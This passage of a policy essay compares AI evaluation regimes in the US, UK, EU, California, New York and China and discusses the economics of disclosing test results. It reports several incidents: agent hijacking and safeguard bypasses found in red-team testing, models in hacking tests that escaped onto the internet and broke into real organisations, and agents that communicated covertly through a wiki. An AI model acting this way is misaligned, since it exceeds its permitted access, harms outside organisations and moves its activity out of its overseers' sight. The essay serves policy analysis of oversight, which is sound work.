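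Section 3 states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. Developers can decline any of the steps. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers stay out, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

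### What evaluators and developers get

Government evaluators need more access than an ordinary customer has, because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

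The AI Security Institute has set out similar needs. It wants a version of the model trained only to be helpful, alongside the version the public will get. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further. Evaluators can then compare the versions to find out what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The institute also asks developers for regular technical discussions and the results of their own tests. It needs some secrecy too, such as a guarantee that developers will not log its questions.

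Developers get expert testing they could not easily buy. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. At first the CAISI team thought OpenAI's security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonated the user on other websites.

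This kind of finding is also useful for quality assurance because it protects paying customers, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part. They have much less commercial reason to share a result that might delay a launch.

### Informing without certifying

UK AISI's stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI is. It has no regulatory powers and does not certify models. In 2024, it said the science of evaluation was too young for an evaluator to say confidently that a system was safe. It saw its job as checking companies' claims, helping them improve their safeguards, advancing the science of evaluation and preparing the government for new risks.

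Much of this work resembles the testing that a regulator might want. The institute writes its methods and a draft report before it receives a model, which leaves less room to adjust the test to the result. It has also worked on capability thresholds, to decide in advance which scores would count as crossing them. But an institute that only informs government can report a range of uncertain findings without turning them into a yes or no, and it gives no approval that a developer could advertise. The drawback is that the developer decides what to do about the findings.

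UK AISI has influence with developers even though it cannot give them orders. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the two bodies. UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Those reports may not show everything CAISI found, and in June the administration had stopped it from publishing its own assessments. Still, they show that both developers accepted UK AISI's findings.

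### What governments did with the results

Critics object that evaluation results change little if a government lacks the power to act on them. It might learn that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop its release. Events in 2026 give some idea of what governments do in practice.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners at first. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the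 next best model.

An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). However, the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended network.

The British government acted on the result within days. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders about the finding in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They also cited the institute's estimate that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, instead of every eight as before. At the new rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, rather than slightly less than threefold. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next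 board meeting, get certified under a government security scheme and sign up for free warnings of attacks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services. A week after the letter, the government called on leading AI companies to help it build AI-powered cyber defences.

None of this required power over Anthropic, because the people who needed to act were the possible victims. But the ministers could only ask them to act, and acknowledged that they were recommending the same steps as for traditional attacks. The test result made old advice more urgent, but it may also have made the threat look too immediate. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported a warning from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others that early claims about Mythos risked overstating the threat.

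A discovery about encryption later in the year is a clearer example of information that matters even though nobody has broken a rule. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company, working separately, had discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods used online while it was testing unreleased models. These flaws come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they had been there all along. The companies had told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. US agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

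Early warning is especially valuable for encryption because replacing it is slow. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to need several years to replace it in their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. But the government learned of the weaknesses because two companies ran the tests and chose to report the results. It may also have wanted more than information, since the Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued, arguing that a pause would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

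In June, by contrast, the US government used a power it already had. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model with strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Executive Order 14409, issued ten days before the controls, bars reading its section 3 as authority for licensing.

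The cause, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

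The government had the power to impose the controls, but its own evaluators seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, officials and business leaders.

While those controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, but said it would have preferred not to stagger the rollout. The wider launch followed in July, after technical testing and talks with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official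 denied having given a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need permission. That was legally correct, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

Forceful action may make developers less willing to share what they know. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why developers would cooperate if they believed that the government acted aggressively on inaccurate tests. Anthropic, though, responded to such action by promising government evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. But Anthropic had just had export controls lifted, so its response is not good evidence of how willing other developers would be. Anthropic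 also asked for the rules to be written into "strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers, which voluntary testing cannot provide.

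## The case for evaluation as proof of compliance

The main argument for compliance evaluation is that every frontier developer should follow the same rules, as Anthropic has also urged. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one spends six weeks testing for dangerous capabilities while the other spends two days. If testing is voluntary, the careless company reaches the market first and takes customers from the careful one. If the law requires both to test properly and a regulator enforces it, neither gains an advantage by skipping the work.

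NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) argues that mandatory independent evaluation, where the risk warrants it, provides a check on false claims and risky AI, and gives companies a reason to get better at testing. When NTIA asked for public comments, one commenter thought that the market, if it had any effect on audits, would make them laxer. Another saw little reason for companies to commission an outside audit unless a law or a customer demanded one. OpenAI, however, thought voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release.

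Opponents also pointed to the cost. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another commenter called the costs modest compared with those of developing the AI. Both could be right, because an expense that might force the furniture shop to give up its chatbot would be minor for a frontier developer. The cost is therefore a good reason to limit the duty to the most powerful models and the riskiest uses, but a weak reason to reject it altogether. NTIA also suggests ways to make audits cheaper, such as letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it.

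A legal duty can protect developers as well. Before the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had no published standard to test the model against. Under a good compliance regime, a company knows in advance what it has to show, can answer the regulator's findings, and can challenge a penalty in court.

### Which models the EU covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most developed rules of this kind for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All providers have to document their models, but only those whose models carry "systemic risk" have to evaluate them.

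The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common way to estimate a model's total is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments would just exceed the threshold, at about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations.

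The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model below the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can therefore designate further models, using criteria such as the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model that qualifies.

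### From Article 55 to the Model Report

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluations must include documented adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score a model must reach.

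Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. That month, CSET described the Code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

A developer that follows the chapter starts by identifying the systemic risks its model might pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, the developer decides in advance what level would be unacceptable.

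The developer then tests the model. According to *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the Code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. It must match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the setting in which the developer expects people to use it. If a criminal group could train the model further or let it try a task a hundred times, the testers should do the same. The methods must also reduce the chance that the model deceives the testers.

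Outside evaluators have to assess the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access they should get, including the model's written reasoning, some of its internal workings, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can skip this outside assessment if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, a developer in a hurry may find the second exception easy to use.

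Before placing the model on the market, the developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that the report covers the systemic risks the developer identified, its analysis of them and the measures it took. The developer does not have to wait for approval. It judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and commits not to proceed if it isn't.

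Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but has to prove it another way.

The Code also gives signatories limited legal protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act presumes compliance only where a provider follows a harmonised standard, a formal European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. The EU's most detailed rules on testing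 frontier models therefore bind only the companies that chose to sign.

### The Commission's own tests and fines

*Article 92* (European Commission) allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, so the Commission does not have to rely on what developers report. The office can do this to check whether the provider has complied, if the documents it requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The second reason allows it to test a model even when it does not suspect a breach.

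In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which sets out how these evaluations work. Evaluators can be given as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the source code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained network. This is much deeper access than an evaluator could normally get by asking. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging the evaluators' questions, and it can appoint outside experts after considering whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

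Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. *Article 101* (European Commission) caps a fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million, and the €15 million cap matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if it finds that a provider, intentionally or through negligence, did any of the following:

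- broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignored a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failed to take a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk
- did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

A developer can comply fully with the law even if its model gets a bad test result. For example, it might find that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, add safeguards that deal with the problem, and report all of this to the AI Office. It would break the law if it failed to test properly for the risk, hid what it found, or released the model without adequately reducing the risk.

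The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

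The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, so there has been little time to see how well it works.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act uses a different test for "high-risk" AI systems, which it identifies by what people use them for. A tool that screens job applicants is high-risk even if the model inside it is small and can do nothing dangerous. Before selling the tool, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against legal requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Most providers may do this themselves, but some systems need an outside body. The provider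 then declares that the product conforms and puts the CE mark on it, which is also required for toys.

Conformity assessment suits products with a known purpose and known ways of failing. The provider of the screening tool can look up the legal requirements and check each one. A frontier developer under Article 55 has a more open-ended task, because it must find out what its model can do, including things that nobody intended or thought to list.

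The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The general date had been 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the heavier than expected compliance burden to delays in preparing the standards and in setting up the national bodies that oversee conformity assessment. So the EU now enforces its open-ended duty on frontier models, while the standards for its more conventional product checks are still unfinished.

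### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

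Before releasing a new frontier model, these developers also have to publish a summary of their risk assessment, its results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The law does not prescribe a test or require an outside evaluator, and no state body has to approve the results.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's law more closely, requiring developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The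 law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Both laws address one reason for compliance evaluation, which is to check for false claims. Without them, a developer that published a safety policy and then ignored it might suffer only embarrassment. California can now penalise a developer for departing from its own framework. But a developer that promises very little testing can comply by doing very little, so these laws do less to constrain careless companies.

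### China's pass marks

China's rules come closest to an exam. The Interim Measures of 2023, which are binding regulations for generative AI services, require services that could shape public opinion to undergo a safety assessment and file with the authorities. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an early draft of the technical requirements as a supporting document that makes the measures more specific. The final version is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025.

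The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, copyright infringement, incitement to overthrow the socialist system and, for services such as medical information, serious factual errors. The assessment requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks and is updated at least once a month. It also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another of at least 500 that it should answer even though they touch on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnicity or gender.

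| What the assessor measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions for checking by hand and 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

A model that refused everything would do well on the first two measures but fail the third, so it would not pass. The standard also sets limits for training data. For example, a company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

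A result is easy to check against a numerical pass mark, but the number can make the test look more precise than it is. A model that gives safe answers 89% of the time should fail, yet it would have about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on a single sample of 1,000 questions. The difficulty of the questions matters even more. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, or 1,130 in total. The people who build the bank can choose the remaining 870 freely and write all the questions themselves, so two services with the same score may have been tested on very different questions.

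The standard also tests the content of answers rather than dangerous capabilities. Its list of 31 risks does not include weapons-making, hacking or loss of control, so a model could pass and still pose the extreme risks that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. CSET, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

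### What counts as failure

The regimes differ most in what a developer has to do wrong before anything happens to it.

| Regime | What counts as failure | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Inadequate testing or risk reduction, misleading information, or refusing access | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
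| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Not meeting the Act's list of requirements | No lawful sale in the EU; fines or withdrawal |
| California, SB 53 | Not publishing or reporting, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or departing from the developer's own framework | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not making the required reports, or making false statements | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
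| China, generative AI services | Missing a required result, including any of the pass marks | A verdict of "non-compliant", which can hold up the filing that a public service needs |

A low score is itself a failure only under the Chinese standard. The American penalties look small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion a year, though bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

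Most other countries are further from attaching a consequence to a test. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules, as of 30 July 2026, of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. They distinguish evaluation, which uses red-teaming and capability tests to measure what a model does, from verification, which uses audits, certification and conformity assessment to check whether a claim about the model is true.

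A rule needs both measurement and verification to give much assurance. Suppose a developer claims that it tested its model for hacking ability and found nothing serious. An auditor could verify that the tests took place and were reported accurately without noticing that they were far too easy. An evaluator who measured the model's hacking ability directly would find this out but might have no power to act on it. The EU's regime for frontier models combines measurement and verification. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model, and the AI Office can check the developer's account or evaluate the model itself. California relies mainly on verification, because its attorney general can act on false statements and broken commitments but has no state test results to compare them with.

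Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. The other 130 are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. By their detailed count, two of the six binding provisions require developers to evaluate their own models: the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. In the abstract, however, they count only the EU's.

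Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, and only thirty allow assessment by an independent third party. Most of the provisions name a kind of test without specifying the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failing. Tests of human uplift appear only in the EU's Code of Practice and in UK AISI's description of its own approach. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have agreed to require tests but mostly haven't defined what it would mean to pass one.

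Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Some governments have other ways to partly enforce testing. Japan, for example, requires testing from companies that want to sell generative AI to the government, including a new check after a major model update. A supplier that fails can lose a contract, but the rule doesn't apply to companies that sell only to private customers.

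### Writing tests into law

Critics of compliance evaluation object that the law fixes tests before the science is settled. Several of NTIA's commenters argued this, and one, writing about AI in hiring, said there were no mature, accepted standards for measuring bias yet. If lawmakers choose a test too early, companies may have to keep running it for years after researchers have found a better one. The EU's experience gives the objection some support. The EU passed its rules for high-risk systems expecting standards to be ready in time, but they weren't, and it had to postpone the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months.

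A law can require a developer to use a justified method without naming the test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act does this by referring to the state of the art, which changes as researchers learn more. A list of approved testing methods written when GPT-3 came out would have left out step-by-step prompting, but a duty to use the state of the art would have covered it once testers knew how well it worked. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for methods that are at least state of the art, but allows a simpler one if it is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. A small improvement to a weak model may therefore need only a quick check.

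This answers the objection fairly well, but it makes the law harder to enforce. If the law required a score of 90%, a score of 88% would clearly be a breach. But to fine a developer for poor testing under Article 55, the Commission would have to establish what the state of the art was at the time and show that the developer intentionally or negligently fell short of it. The developer could probably find respectable experts to defend its choice of method. Withholding a document or refusing access to a model is much easier to prove, so the Commission has a reason to begin with those breaches, even if weak testing is the greater danger.

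One compromise is to require developers to write down, before testing, which method they will use, why they consider it adequate, and what result would stop a release. The regulator then checks whether the developer followed its plan, which takes less scientific judgement than deciding how the developer should have tested. The EU's Code and SB 53 both work partly in this way. The compromise depends on somebody being able to reject a plan that is too weak. The AI Office can question a developer's methods and require it to reduce a risk, but California's attorney general has no power to demand a more ambitious framework.

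## Does a legal duty make developers test more or less?

Supporters of compulsory evaluation expect developers to test too little unless the law requires it, because testing takes time and a bad result can delay a launch. Sceptics worry that a company that has to report whatever it finds may decide not to test. Supporters are mostly thinking of a duty to test, while sceptics are mostly thinking of a duty to disclose, and a law can impose either without the other.

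### What developers do voluntarily

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company runs or lets others run, and "information sharing" covers what it tells the public and governments.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
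|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The overall scores average about 1.3, where an A is 4.0. The institute campaigns for stricter rules. Its experts relied mainly on public documents, so a company that tests a lot but publishes little would get a low grade. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Still, the scores vary widely for companies selling similar products, which fits the supporters' argument that careful developers bear costs that others avoid.

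Developers can also weaken or drop voluntary promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all done this with pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Companies vary just as much in what they publish about their models. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores this out of 100, and its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Safety reports sometimes come out after customers have started using a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short report on the model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August.

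There is some evidence that legal duties change this. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI wrote one public document around its regulatory obligations. But some of the frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. The deadlines seem to have led to better documents, which is weaker evidence that they led to more testing.

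### When a company would rather not know

The sceptics' worry has a basis in economics. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. In the model, firms learn more when they are free to withhold unfavourable findings.

An invented example shows why. A product is good with probability 0.7 and flawed with probability 0.3. Buyers would pay 100 for a good one and 40 for a flawed one, but nobody can tell which it is without a test that costs 4. A firm that doesn't test can charge the average value of 82 (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40).

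Suppose the law makes firms disclose their test results. A firm that tests will get 100 if the product is good and 40 if it is flawed. On average it earns 70 + 12 − 4 = 78. It would earn 82 without testing, so it doesn't test, and the duty to disclose gives buyers no information.

If the law allows silence, a firm that tests can announce a good result and hide a bad one. As long as buyers pay 82 for a product with no announced result, testing earns 70 + 0.3 × 82 − 4 = 90.6 on average, more than the 82 from selling untested. Every firm therefore wants to test, so buyers work out that a silent firm has found a flaw and offer it only 40. Firms still test, because testing then earns 78 on average and an untested product sells for 40.

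In this version, buyers can infer the flaw from a firm's silence. Polinsky and Shavell show that they may not be able to if some firms find testing too expensive, because buyers can't tell a firm that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a flaw. Suppose the test costs 4 for half the firms and 30 for the rest, and only the first half test. Out of 100 firms, 50 are silent because they haven't tested and 15 because they found a flaw. Buyers will pay the average value of those 65 products, which is about 72 ((50 × 82 + 15 × 40) ÷ 65). The 15 firms that found a flaw then sell their product for about 32 more than it is worth.

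Letting firms stay silent about their test results leads more of them to test, but it also lets them hide what buyers most need to know. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

Compulsory disclosure also has a less harmful effect in their model than in the example. Real buyers differ in how much they want a product, and a firm that knows the risk can set a more profitable price. Some firms therefore test even though they have to publish the result, but probably too few do. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. A firm would then refuse to pay 6 for a test worth 10 to society, because the test is worth only 5 to the firm.

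The result also changes if the firm can repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a repair costing 20 makes a flawed product as good as the others. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests now earns 70 + 0.3 × (100 − 20) − 4 = 90, more than the 82 it earns without testing. AI developers can often make such repairs by retraining a model or adding a filter. The sceptics' argument therefore applies mainly to problems that a developer cannot fix without losing something customers pay for, such as a model's skill at finding software flaws.

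### Compulsory tests and harm to strangers

If the law requires the test as well as the disclosure, a firm can no longer choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be right if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not how toxic its smoke is. A company can obey these rules without learning how well its brakes stop a heavier rider or how toxic the smoke from its mattresses is.

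A firm could also choose a poor test. Suppose a superficial test costs 1 and never finds the flaw. A firm that has to test and publish would earn 81 with the superficial test and 78 with the proper one. The EU's demand for state-of-the-art methods is meant to rule this out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar loophole in reporting laws. If a company has to report only what turns up in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it.

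The effect of a disclosure duty on testing also depends on who is harmed. In Polinsky and Shavell's model the harm falls on buyers, who will pay more for a product they know to be safe. Suppose instead that the flaw harms only strangers, and buyers would pay 100 whether or not the product is safe. An untested product then earns 100 and a tested one earns 96 after the cost of the test, whether or not the firm has to publish the result. Letting firms withhold results no longer encourages testing, because buyers won't pay extra for a good result. Extreme risks fall largely on people other than the buyer, so the economic case for voluntary disclosure is much weaker for them than for a chatbot that gets refunds wrong.

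Liability gives a firm some reason to avoid harming strangers, but only up to the value of the firm's assets. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, another economic analysis, finds that the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on liability depends partly on whether the firm faces substantial liability for the harm.

The leading developers do test for harm to strangers, although the example predicts that they wouldn't. They may want to protect their reputations or prevent stricter laws, and many of their staff take the risks seriously. A high hacking score can also help to sell a model to security teams. The grades from C+ to F suggest that these motives are stronger at some developers than at others.

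### Models that left their tests

Disclosures by three developers in the summer of 2026 partly tested the theory. Each revealed that a model had reached the internet during a hacking test and broken into a real organisation's systems.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI announced its own involvement on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it.

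Anthropic had more freedom to stay silent. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed, so the public might never have found out if Anthropic had not looked or had said nothing. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

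Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* attributes the story to unnamed people familiar with the matter, so Meta may have had little choice but to confirm it. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors had left Meta's and Anthropic's models with internet access, whereas OpenAI's agent got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

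Anthropic's review counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, because the company searched for incidents and published what it found. But it searched only after a competitor's disclosure had shown it what to look for. Its earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in its records for about three months. A duty to report known incidents would not have brought that evidence to light sooner, but a duty to review the records of dangerous tests might have.

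In all three cases, testing put outsiders at risk. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and now argues that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in. OpenAI, which also disclosed incidents in tests run by outside evaluators, said it wanted independent laboratories to be able to keep testing safely. A law that required more hacking tests without rules on containing them could cause more such incidents.

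In another case, voluntary disclosure failed. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, which they used to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that, a day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

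Eleven days later, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for such disclosures, along with six new reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now propose a case for publication, but the company still decides which to publish.

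### Did any law require the disclosures?

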